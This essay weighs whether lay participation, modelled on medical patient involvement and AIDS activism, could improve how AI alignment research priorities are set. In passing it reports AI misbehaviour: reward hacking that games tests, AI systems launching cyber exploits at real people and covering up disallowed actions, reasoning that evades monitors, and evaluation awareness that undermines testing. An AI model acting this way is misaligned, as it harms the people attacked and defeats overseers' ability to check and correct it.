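# Can lay participation improve the research agenda of AI alignment?

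## What an alignment research agenda is, who sets it, and what lay participation means

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend and checking that they do. Definitions vary, and Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that many researchers in practice settle for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", since scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse of AI.

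A research agenda is the set of questions that a field funds, staffs and treats as important. In alignment, company teams, funders, expert gatherings and individual researchers each decide part of the agenda, and the public has almost no formal role. Medical funders have spent more than twenty years trying to give patients and the public a say in what scientists study. They call this patient and public involvement (PPI), meaning research done with or by patients and the public rather than on them. Lay participation is a more general term for giving people who are not researchers in a field a structured part in its research decisions.

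### What alignment researchers work on

Most of the work falls into five lines, which overlap a good deal. Researchers on training methods try to instil the intended behaviour. This is hard because a system learns whatever its developers reward, which may differ from what they wanted. Casper and colleagues cite a documented case in which a model wrote "let's hack" and then produced code that passed its tests without solving the problem. Researchers on oversight and monitoring study how people, or increasingly other AI systems, can watch a trained model at work and stop it when it goes wrong.

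Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model instead of its outputs. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has trained Claude to translate its internal numbers into readable text. Evaluations test what a model can do and tends to do, often before release. The remaining line of research is about whose values a system should follow when people disagree. *Aligned to who?*, an entry in Shallow Review's catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that this work has only 5 to 15 full-time staff.

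### Who decides

AI companies have the most influence over the alignment research agenda because they own the most capable models and the computers needed to experiment on them. Anthropic divides the work among teams, including one, described in *Alignment*, that handles training, evaluation and oversight, and another that handles interpretability.

For years the interpretability team's main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had moved much of its effort to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

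One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who check a model by reading what it writes will therefore miss more, which makes tools that inspect its internal activity more urgent. Lindsey also points to incidents that needed explaining. Claude and other systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions that their developers did not allow. The results of the research so far also mattered. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already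 runs.

Lindsey presents all this as the team's own decision, made on grounds that specialists could supply and check. The public appears in the account as the people affected by the exploits and as the audience for what Lindsey calls "legible public communication" about the exploits' causes, but it has no part in the decision. That doesn't mean the team chose badly, since an outsider could hardly have known that written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to what models do. But the team also decided how much effort to move from a long-range attempt at full understanding to this year's problems, and no experiment can settle that question.

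A year earlier, the corresponding team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help the arrival of human-level AI go well. The team chooses these problems by its comparative advantage and measures progress empirically. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on work at Anthropic, where a simple way of steering a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. Researchers at rival companies therefore influence one another's agendas through results and blog posts.

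Outside the companies, funders set much of the research agenda. Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million in five months on its 2025 call for proposals. According to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*, staff drew up the list of research areas "in consultation with our technical advisors". MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes placements with the funder in *Coefficient Giving*. Trainees' tasks include writing a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, after a literature review and many conversations with people outside the organisation. Trainees also interview outside experts to assess whether a possible topic is important, neglected and tractable. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, offers grants of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, under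 its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). Grants of this size can determine what a university group works on for three years.

Individual researchers can still propose questions that nobody has listed, and funders often invite such proposals, but the researchers need someone to fund the work.

### Whether recent calls and consensus documents gave lay people a role

The largest recent public effort is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round ended with more than £27 million for over 60 projects. The backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

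UK AISI wrote the list of questions. According to its *Our priority research areas*, each is meant to help either prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or design systems that don't attempt them. In its introduction for alignment researchers, UK AISI explains that it picked areas it thinks the safety community underrates, and that some topics get more detail largely because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them. For example, many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can no longer easily check. UK AISI intends to even this out in later versions, but advocates of lay participation would expect a list to follow its drafters' interests in this way.

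UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes applications "from everyone", but this means researchers new to the subject. Applicants must belong to a university, a non-profit or a company, and the form has a space for their five most relevant research outputs. Reviewers assess whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor before a separate panel assesses it. Each funder in the coalition may also score it by its own criteria. UK AISI gives lay people no role at any stage and does not ask applicants whether they have consulted any. The closest it comes is asking them, under "actionable", to explain how findings will reach "key stakeholders" and meet the needs of industry or regulators. The advisory board is also made up of experts.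 According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, its members include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

Bengio and Kolter also took part in the first *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to state what researchers across countries and companies agree on. Eight experts wrote a draft based on existing frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. More than 100 conference participants from 11 countries then commented on it over several rounds, in writing and in person. The paper lists every contributor with a university, an AI company, a government agency or a specialist organisation. "Civil society" here means people such as the staff of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit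 that campaigns on AI risk. The 2026 edition followed a similar procedure, with a steering committee of 14 and participants from 13 countries.

Both editions' introductions list "the broader public" among those who must work together for AI to turn out well, but neither account of the process includes a step at which the public does anything. In 2026 the drafters made societal resilience (preparing society for failures and misuse) a main research area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Harm to ordinary people can therefore change the agenda, but only after it has happened and as experts interpret it.

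Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2024), who favour public deliberation, argue in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* that developers should seek feedback from a diverse set of stakeholders before they deploy powerful systems. But their own agenda came out of conversations among researchers and practitioners, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and they dropped proposals that found little support among the participants.

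### Questions, behaviour and data

People who claim that the public already has a say in alignment usually conflate three activities: choosing research questions, choosing how a model should behave, and supplying data or ratings. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, illustrates how these activities differ.

A user who clicks a thumbs-up under an answer supplies a rating. The company may train its next model on millions of these ratings, but the user has no control over the result. Because this training rewards answers that users approve of, it may even teach the model to pander to them. Interviews also collect information from users without giving them control over its use. Nearly 81,000 users accepted Anthropic's invitation to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* explains that the company uses such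 findings to improve its models and products. Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

If a company instead convenes a panel to decide whether a chatbot should contradict a user who describes a delusion, the panel is choosing how the chatbot should behave. Developers record such choices in documents they call specifications or constitutions, and several have asked members of the public to contribute to rules for AI systems.

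A panel that helps to set the research agenda would instead help decide whether researchers should spend the next three years on detecting harm to vulnerable users, on methods for reading a model's internal activity, or on something that no expert has listed. A company could consult millions of people about how its models should behave and still leave the research agenda entirely to its staff. Ranking research questions requires some idea of what research can achieve, so evidence that people can write sensible rules for a chatbot is weak evidence that they can rank research questions.

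### Which people, and how to ask them

Lay people may be affected people or members of the general public. Affected people have lived experience, meaning first-hand knowledge of a condition, a harm or the use of a product. Many people already have such experience of AI, including users whose chatbots encouraged harmful beliefs and the owners of a system that an AI agent broke into. The general public also includes the 6.8 billion people who, on an estimate that Casper and colleagues cite, do not use generative AI. An organiser who wants information will look for affected people, while one who wants a group that can speak for society will draw a sample of the public. A few keen volunteers may be neither affected nor representative. Loss of human control over advanced AI, one of the gravest risks that alignment researchers study, does not fit this distinction because it would affect everyone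 but nobody has experienced it.

How people are asked matters as much as who is asked. A poll records opinions people already hold. In deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly, participants receive information and discuss it before they judge. A wiki survey, in which people choose online between pairs of statements and may add their own, is closer to a poll because it usually involves no discussion. Polls are quick and can reach thousands, and they probably capture real opinions on familiar matters, such as chatbots for children. But if a pollster had asked whether Anthropic's team should stop trying to fully explain neural networks, most respondents would have made up an opinion on the spot.

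Deliberation deals with that problem but costs more per person. Curtis and colleagues regard it as an open question which deliberative processes work best, and they call for experiments. They also warn of "democracy washing", where participants get no real power. People in medical research call this danger tokenism, meaning involvement that is visible but cannot change a decision.

### From priorities to results

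For lay participation to improve alignment research, three things have to happen in turn: priorities change, funding follows, results improve.

Priorities change if lay people produce a list that differs from the one experts would have written alone. Medicine has a well-established procedure for this in the priority setting partnership (PSP) of the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on a Top 10 list of unanswered research questions. Anyone can compare such a list with what researchers were already studying. Researchers can check whether funding follows through grant mapping, which compares funded studies with the list. They can check whether results improve by comparing studies that involved patients with similar studies that did not.

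If any link fails, the effect on research stops there. A panel might agree with the experts on everything, or produce a surprising list that no funder reads. In alignment, the link between priorities and funding looks especially weak. Casper and colleagues only "hope" that their consensus will inform research funding, and the backers of the Alignment Project may apply their own criteria. Even a list by a hundred experts binds nobody, so a list by lay people will need a funder or company that promises in advance to consider the results and answer them, without promising to adopt them.

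The link between funding and better results is harder to test in alignment than in medicine. Medical researchers can count the patients who recovered in a clinical trial. Alignment researchers often have to judge their methods by evaluations, and some recent models can detect when they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found so much evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

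## The view that the public should help choose the questions

Advocates of public involvement in research usually give two reasons for it. The moral argument is that people who bear the risks of research, or pay for it, should have a say in what researchers study. The practical argument is that outsiders notice questions that insiders miss, so involving outsiders improves the research. Many advocates hold both views and switch freely between them, but one could be right and the other wrong.

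### What each argument has to show

*Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024) distinguishes instrumental from intrinsic reasons for including a group in setting priorities for health research. A reason is instrumental if including the group should produce better results, and intrinsic if including it is valuable whatever the results. One instrumental reason is that patients know what it is like to live with a disease, and another is that funders may take more notice of priorities they helped to set. An intrinsic reason is that citizens have a right to representation when their government sets the priorities.

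The bioethicist Danielle Wenner, whose work Millum and colleagues review, takes the moral argument furthest. Clinical research shapes health systems that nobody can opt out of and that deeply affect people's lives, so Wenner concludes that everyone has standing to claim a voice in its priorities, including those of private companies. Her argument applies easily to alignment, where companies choose many of the questions and a serious failure could harm people who have never used a chatbot. Taxpayers also fund some alignment research, for instance through the government bodies that back the Alignment Project.

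The philosopher Arnon Keren doubts that equality requires so much. Keren (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that equal rights include the right to property, and that owners may, within limits, decide how to use what is theirs without a vote. On that view, Anthropic may spend its own money on whatever interpretability research it likes. Wenner would presumably answer that ownership matters less when everyone else has to live with the consequences. Experiments can't settle this disagreement. They can only show whether a particular exercise gave people what they are owed according to the moral argument, which means checking who took part and whether they could change anything.

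If lay participation did not improve research, the argument from results would fail, but the moral argument would be unaffected. The argument from results also requires only a few dozen people with the right experience, while the moral argument requires a group that can represent everyone at risk.

### Kitcher's well-ordered science

In books published in 2001 and 2011, the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed the best-known account of how public values should guide a research agenda. He observes that most truths are not worth knowing, so science has to aim at significant ones, and what is significant depends on people's interests and circumstances. Kitcher doubts that anyone can define well-being objectively, and he has no formula for adding up different people's interests. So he defines the right agenda as the one people would choose under ideal conditions.

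Kitcher imagines a group of deliberators who represent every point of view in the human population, including those of people not yet born. They start with different preferences about what scientists should study. Scientists then explain the possible lines of research, what each might achieve and whom it would affect. The deliberators discuss this and revise their preferences in light of other people's needs, forming what Kitcher calls tutored preferences. *Science's Social Responsibility*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of his work, describes the remaining steps. Once the deliberators agree which problems matter and how much, impartial experts estimate the chances of solving them. A disinterested arbitrator uses both sets of judgements to draw up possible agendas, and the deliberators vote on which one best reflects the community's wishes. Science is "well-ordered" to the extent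 that scientists pursue the research this procedure would select.

Kitcher includes the tutoring because he fears that ordinary voting on science would become a "tyranny of the ignorant". It has to correct selfishness as well as ignorance. In alignment, deliberators might begin by caring only about chatbots that mislead their own children. They would then learn what researchers think could go wrong with more capable systems, hear from people with other worries, and decide how much weight each problem deserves.

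Members of the public would not decide whether a monitoring method works. Kitcher's procedure is for selecting lines of research, and the deliberators do not judge findings at any step. He extends the ideal to some other matters, such as ethical limits on experiments. But Keren points out that using moral values to choose questions is much less controversial than using them to decide which answers to accept. This makes sense, because people's wishes can affect how important a question is but not how much deception a monitor catches. Even in setting the agenda, Kitcher leaves it to experts to estimate what research can achieve.

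Kitcher's own example is health research, where, according to a well-known criticism, only 10% of the money went to the diseases that caused 90% of the world's burden of illness. He thinks ideal deliberators would reject this split and, leaving aside how tractable each disease is, would study diseases in proportion to the suffering they cause.

Kitcher did not propose actually holding this discussion, however. He thought that a population-wide imitation of it would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", since real people deliberate imperfectly and at great cost (Larroulet Philippi 2019, *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*). Advocates usually cite AIDS research as evidence of what happens when real outsiders press their questions on scientists.

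### AIDS activists and the rules of drug trials

In the late 1980s American AIDS patients had one approved antiviral drug, AZT, and little time to wait for others. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Many belonged to ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed activists, researchers and officials for *Impure Science* (1996), the standard history of what followed.

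The activists soon saw that faster approval was of little use without good drugs to approve, so they turned to the clinical trials. Most had no scientific training. Mark Harrington, a writer who became a leader of ACT UP's treatment committee in New York, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Activists often started with one trial's protocol and worked backwards to learn how the drug acted, how the virus reproduced and how regulators made decisions. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), Epstein stresses that learning the scientific language got them a hearing, because researchers felt bound by their own norms to answer a competent argument.

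AIDS activists knew why trials were failing. Researchers wanted "clean" data and excluded anyone who took other medicines or had unusual test results. One New York site screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who were eligible. In 1988, Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a patient group in San Francisco, told infectious disease specialists that patients with no other source of treatment were bribing their way into trials, sharing pills to dilute the risk of a placebo, and dropping out. He argued that giving them the drugs elsewhere would improve the data. Delaney may have exaggerated, because researchers who tested the blood of patients on placebo in one large AZT trial found very little sharing.

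The rules did change. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed a "parallel track" devised by activists, which let patients who could not join a trial get the drug free while the trial went on. Fauci had feared that nobody would then enrol in trials, but he later said that the policy "hasn't hampered anything". In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed two articles, one by leading statisticians and one by a prominent AIDS researcher, that called for broader entry criteria and praised or urged involving patients. Between 1988 and 1994, the white share of new participants in the government's main trial network fell from 82% to 56%, and the ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1.

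There is less evidence that activists changed the questions. In one clear case, a doctor told a patient that he had to stop taking AZT before he could join a trial of a drug to save his sight. The patient believed AZT was controlling his dementia and, with an ACT UP member's support, asked whether anyone had studied the two drugs together. The discussions led to a new study that alternated them. Activists also gained votes on committees that helped decide which studies received money. But Epstein finds that they had much less influence on basic research and on the dispute over what causes AIDS than on how researchers ran trials.

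The activists also sometimes pushed for the wrong thing. To speed up approvals, they pressed the FDA to accept a rise in T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, as evidence that a drug worked. Epstein thinks the agency would not have done so in 1991 without them. Fauci favoured the measure as well, but several statisticians had doubts. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde reported that patients who took AZT early had higher T-cell counts than those who waited, but survived no better. After three years, 92% of the early group were alive, against 93% of the others. American researchers had stopped a similar trial in 1989, after about a year, when early results favoured AZT. One of them recalled that they would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld those results. In Britain, which had fewer patients and quieter activists, the Concorde investigators kept going and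 got a more informative result.

Other forces could explain some of what the activists achieved. Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation, the *Wall Street Journal* and the White House had long wanted to loosen the FDA's control over new drugs. Many of the new trial rules were already standard in cancer research, and government statisticians had been recommending them for years. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the AIDS trials, remembered that what the activists wanted "pretty much was what we wanted too". The activists also had unusual advantages, since their leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men from communities that were already organised.

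These explanations reduce the activists' share of the credit but don't remove it. AIDS researchers had not taken the statisticians' advice, though it had been available for years. Most likely, activists forced researchers to adopt reforms that some experts already favoured, and added first-hand knowledge of what patients would put up with. That supports the argument from results, though more for how research is conducted than for how its questions are chosen. The activists also had leverage that would be hard to reproduce in alignment, because a drug trial cannot run without patients, whereas most alignment experiments need only a model and a computer.

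### What advocates of participation in AI ask for

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways to gather public input on technology, applies both arguments to AI. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* describes a default in which technologists build, investors decide what to build, and regulators steer away from the risks. It argues that this fails when the consequences affect a whole society, because a few firms' incentives cannot produce a public vision and policy moves too slowly. It proposes instead "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary people discuss their needs, hopes and fears, and the organisers pass the results to AI companies and policymakers.

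The Collective Intelligence Project planned two pilots in 2023, with OpenAI and Anthropic as its first partners. One, which became a risk-ranking exercise with OpenAI, would ask what questions people had about AI's impact and how to build evaluations around those questions. This comes close to setting a research agenda, since someone has to develop the evaluations. The other pilot was about the product, specifically how models should behave when values conflict.

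Most other proposals are less directly concerned with research. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a report whose summary appears on a Social Science Research Council website, calls for public deliberation to feed into the United Nations' dialogue on AI and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Without it, according to the summary, AI policy will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. Funders would sponsor community assemblies, but the summary does not propose letting those assemblies steer the funders' research grants. Also according to the summary, evidence about AI often lags behind the harm and fails to represent much of the world's population. That is partly a criticism of what researchers have chosen to study, and on whose behalf, but the proposed remedy is a public voice in governance.

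Konya, Turan and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). They want governments, companies and eventually very powerful AI systems to act on the "will of humanity", which they define as every person's considered preferences about all possible futures. They propose to estimate it through AI-assisted online deliberation. The estimate would give a system its aims, but a laboratory could not decide from it whether to spend next year on interpretability or on oversight.

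The published case for public participation in AI is mostly about policy and the behaviour of models. Someone could accept all of it and still think that researchers should choose their own problems. To extend this case to the research agenda, advocates need something like Kitcher's argument that choosing problems means choosing between people's interests.

### Whether anyone can know what informed people would want

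Kitcher's ideal depends on preferences that nobody can observe, which is a serious weakness. Larroulet Philippi compares it with John Rawls's thought experiment about which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Philosophers still dispute the answer, even though Rawls kept the problem small, with a short list of options and people who all wanted the same basic goods. Kitcher's problem is larger, because his deliberators bring every perspective in the world and must produce a complete list of projects and decide how much support each should get.

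Even Kitcher's medical example does not follow from his ideal. The deliberators might favour diseases of the worst-off over those that cause the most suffering in total, or insist on equal effort for every patient however hard the disease is to treat. Setting priorities across fields is harder still, because there is no common unit for comparing, say, health with cosmology. Larroulet Philippi argues that a real citizens' panel could not settle these priorities either. Its members could not represent everyone alive and unborn, understand all the research on offer, or devote themselves to each other's wishes as Kitcher requires.

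Kitcher replies that critics confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it, and that without some idea of the goal, attempts to improve science are "leaps in the dark". This doesn't fully answer the critics, because an ideal that nobody can identify gives no guidance either. But advocates of participation don't need to know the ideal. The economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that people can recognise less discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, a funder can see that an agenda neglects the diseases of the poor without knowing what the ideal agenda would be. Keren adds that the practical benefits of democracy come from actually holding votes and discussions. If officials could reliably work out what an ideal public would decide, there would be little need for elections.

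This suggests defending real panels for what they can do and dropping the claim that they reveal what a perfectly informed humanity would want. In a group the size of a panel, we can observe how tutoring changes people's views. Jim Eigo, one of the New York AIDS activists, at first saw no need for placebos in any trial. By 1991, after two years of discussions with statisticians, he accepted that a short trial with a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to answer an important question.

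Such a change of mind is harder to interpret. Eigo had probably just understood the statistics. But Epstein also records activists who complained that their most expert colleagues had lost touch with the patients they spoke for. A researcher, John Phair, told him that some of the sophisticated activists forgot that an idea "might not sell" to other patients. The people who teach a panel about alignment will mostly be alignment researchers, and if the panel's members come to agree with them, an observer will find it hard to tell whether the members have learned something or merely deferred.

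## The view that researchers should choose the questions

If a lay panel would learn most of what it knows about alignment from alignment researchers, letting the researchers decide what to study might be simpler. People who take this view can give the public's interests just as much weight and still think that specialists will serve those interests better if they choose their own questions.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

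Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, wrote *The Republic of Science* (1962) to oppose British scientists who wanted the government to direct research towards public welfare. He imagines a team that has to finish a large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, the team fails, because few pieces in any one share fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest look for what has just become possible. Nobody knows the finished picture, so nobody can plan the order of the work. If one person directed all the others, the team would be only as effective as that person.

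On this account, scientists do the same when they read one another's results and choose their next problem accordingly. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping areas together cover all of science. The resulting shared opinion steers jobs, journal space and grants towards what Polanyi calls the "growing points" of science. Lay people have no part in this, because they are not among the colleagues from whose results and criticism scientists learn to recognise a good problem. Medicine long worked in a similar way. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe et al., 2015) reports that most trials that Britain's Medical Research Council and medical charities funded between 1980 and 2002 began as researchers' proposals.

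Polanyi supports the argument with two stories. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi argues that Einstein could hardly have chosen the problem for its uses if two well-informed people could not see them forty years later.

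The other story begins in the summer of 1945, when the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to name neglected subjects that deserved more support. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it "vague and trivial". The Society sent its recommendations to the universities a year later, but they had almost no effect. One was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, and nobody mentioned it to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry at Manchester. He concluded that if the Royal Society could not improve on scientists' own choices, no central authority could.

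Neither story proves much. Polanyi had opposed the Royal Society's exercise from the start. Experts wrote the lists, so the failure of the lists doesn't show that lay people would do worse. The universities, which made the appointments, had also never agreed to follow the lists. The relativity story counts against anyone who claims to foresee the uses of research, including experts.

The jigsaw argument itself is better. A good example is the Anthropic result on steering models that influenced Google DeepMind's change of course on interpretability. A lay panel would probably not have noticed that result, let alone seen what it made possible.

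But Polanyi was describing university science, and he sets aside industrial and government laboratories. He also warns that where scientific opinion is weak, "politics and business play havoc" with appointments and grants. Alignment researchers at companies choose among problems that their employers will pay for, using models that their employers own. Companies pay both for research that makes chatbots follow instructions better and for research that tests whether models are unsafe. They have an obvious interest in favoring the first, because it improves the product, while evidence that a model is unsafe delays its sale.

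Some of the distortion comes from researchers' own habits. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, builds on earlier criticism of AI researchers for chasing record benchmark scores and converging on similar approaches. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, objects that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in an "engineering elite". The James Lind Alliance keeps drug companies and similar organisations out of its partnerships because of their commercial interests. In alignment, the same rule would exclude the employers of many of the people who know most about the subject.

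Lay participation also doesn't require the central direction that Polanyi attacked. If a funder let a lay panel steer a tenth of its budget, the panel would be one more group choosing questions alongside researchers, with different ideas about where to look. Polanyi would presumably answer that the panel can't tell which questions are scientifically promising.

### Judging what is tractable

An important problem is a poor choice if nobody can make progress on it, and judging that usually takes technical knowledge of a narrow area. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, a field that includes much of alignment. The experts rated areas out of five for importance and for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The 53 respondents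 were encouraged to rate only areas in which they had personal expertise, and they rated about five each on average. Some no doubt rated fewer than they could have because they were short of time, but if specialists feel able to judge only about a twentieth of the list, outsiders are unlikely to be able to judge more.

Tractability affected the ranking. The experts rated eight areas high for importance but did not think that $10 million and two years would achieve much in them. Some were in security engineering, such as controlling access to models, and others concerned a deep understanding of what happens inside a model. Lay people who had heard only why such understanding matters might well have put it first. In hindsight, the experts' doubts seem fairly well founded, since Anthropic has had trouble fully explaining its models, though its work on translating internal activity into text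 has gone better than the ratings would suggest.

The survey also shows how few expert judgements a ranking can rest on. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and about one in ten took part. The top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, received three ratings for importance and four for tractability. The organisers recruited mainly by inviting people who had published in the listed areas, so many respondents were probably rating their own line of work. All but one respondent considered at least one area both important and tractable.

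Importance, the other half of the score, is only partly a technical matter. Respondents judged whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, which the survey defined as more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. Judging which research would reduce a given harm takes expertise, but laypeople can also decide what counts as severe, and a different definition could change the ranking. A lay panel might care just as much about children becoming dependent on chatbots, a harm that might never reach either threshold.

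That is a reason to let lay people choose only the problems and leave specialists to estimate which are solvable, as Kitcher does in his ideal of well-ordered science. The James Lind Alliance divides the work in roughly this way. According to its *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*, patients, carers and clinicians vote on the priorities, while researchers who are not clinicians may help with everything except the vote. Before the vote, an information specialist turns thousands of survey answers into summary questions and checks that existing research has not already answered them. The items in the final Top 10 "are not usually precisely worded research questions", and funders and researchers may have to work out afterwards what to study.

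Participants may choose a problem that nobody can yet solve, and find out only when they take it to a funder. In alignment, organisers could reduce this risk by showing participants, before they vote, experts' estimates of how tractable each problem is and how many experts contributed to each estimate.

### Harms without victims

Only people with experience of a health problem can take part in a James Lind Alliance partnership, but nobody has experience of losing control of an advanced AI system. An agenda based on lived experience could therefore give more weight to harms that have already happened, such as bad advice from chatbots, than to ones that might be far worse. Experts lean towards the potentially worse harms. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

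This is a sound objection to consulting only people whom AI has already harmed. It is weaker against consulting a sample of the general public, because researchers haven't experienced a loss of control either. They reason from experiments, theory and smaller incidents, and they can explain that reasoning to other people. Some of these incidents, such as the cyber exploits by AI systems, have victims, who could describe how the attack harmed them and how they discovered it, but not how a much more capable system would behave.

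A funder that worried about drift could also reserve part of its budget for risks that nobody has yet experienced. The right size for that reserve depends on how much help people with present problems should give up to protect people from a possible catastrophe, and alignment researchers have no special authority on that question.

### Values for the public, research for researchers

Someone who wants researchers to choose the questions can still support a large role for the public. The public would decide what AI systems may do, whose instructions they should follow and which risks are unacceptable, and researchers would find out how to build systems that comply. Similarly, legislators limit the lead in drinking water but leave chemists to work out how to measure it.

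Chemists already know how to measure lead, so limits on it can be enforced. But if a citizens' assembly decides that AI systems must never deceive their users, the rule will have little effect until researchers can detect deception reliably. That may take years if funders have spent their money on something else. Whoever chooses the research questions therefore also influences which of the public's rules anyone can enforce.

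Choosing between whole areas of research involves values too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that alignment is only one of the defences against AI risks and that society's resilience is the most neglected. Whether a million dollars would do more good in one area than the other depends partly on facts and partly on how people would weigh frequent failures that society can recover from against a small chance of one that it can't.

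Rules can still steer research indirectly. If a government required companies to show, before releasing a model, that it does not deceive the people overseeing it, the companies would have good reason to pay for research on detecting deception. That might change the agenda more than a Top 10 list that no funder had agreed to consider, and it would not require lay people to assess research proposals. Such rules might be enough to meet the moral argument for participation, but they would not meet the argument from results if outsiders notice questions that neither researchers nor regulators have thought of.

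### Whether there is time

Even if lay participation would improve the agenda, it might come too late. A priority setting partnership typically takes 12 to 18 months to agree on priorities, according to the James Lind Alliance's *Guidebook* (2021), partly because organisers need time to reach patients and carers and rarely work on it full time. Promoting the list and turning it into research questions can take months or years more. Tatum found in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* that only 17% of 525 priorities had led to funded research.

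Medical studies are slow as well. In an Italian public programme on rare diseases, the median time from signing the contract to publishing the results was 74 months, according to *Italian program for independent research on drugs*. Patients with rare diseases may be unusually hard to recruit, but other studies are not much faster. Trials covered by *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* took a median of 26 months to enrol their participants. *Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded studies* (Chinnery, Young and colleagues, 2013) found a median of 22 months between the end of follow-up and publication in a British programme. Those two stages add up to about four years, not counting the time spent following the last patients.

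A partnership followed by a study at the Italian pace would take 86 to 92 months, or more than seven years, even if a funder signed the contract on the day the list came out. Alignment research should be quicker, because most experiments need no patients. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, now concentrates on work that should help within 18 months. The table shows when results would arrive if each process began in December 2026 and funding were available immediately.

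| Process | List of priorities | First results |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership (12–18 months), then a medical study (74 months) | December 2027 to June 2028 | February to August 2034 |
| Partnership (12–18 months), then an alignment project (6–18 months) | December 2027 to June 2028 | June 2028 to December 2029 |
| Expert survey like that of O'Brien and colleagues (about 7 months), then an alignment project (6–18 months) | July 2027 | January 2028 to January 2029 |

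Some forecasters think all of these dates are too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. On these forecasts, a partnership that started now would probably deliver its list after such an AI had arrived.

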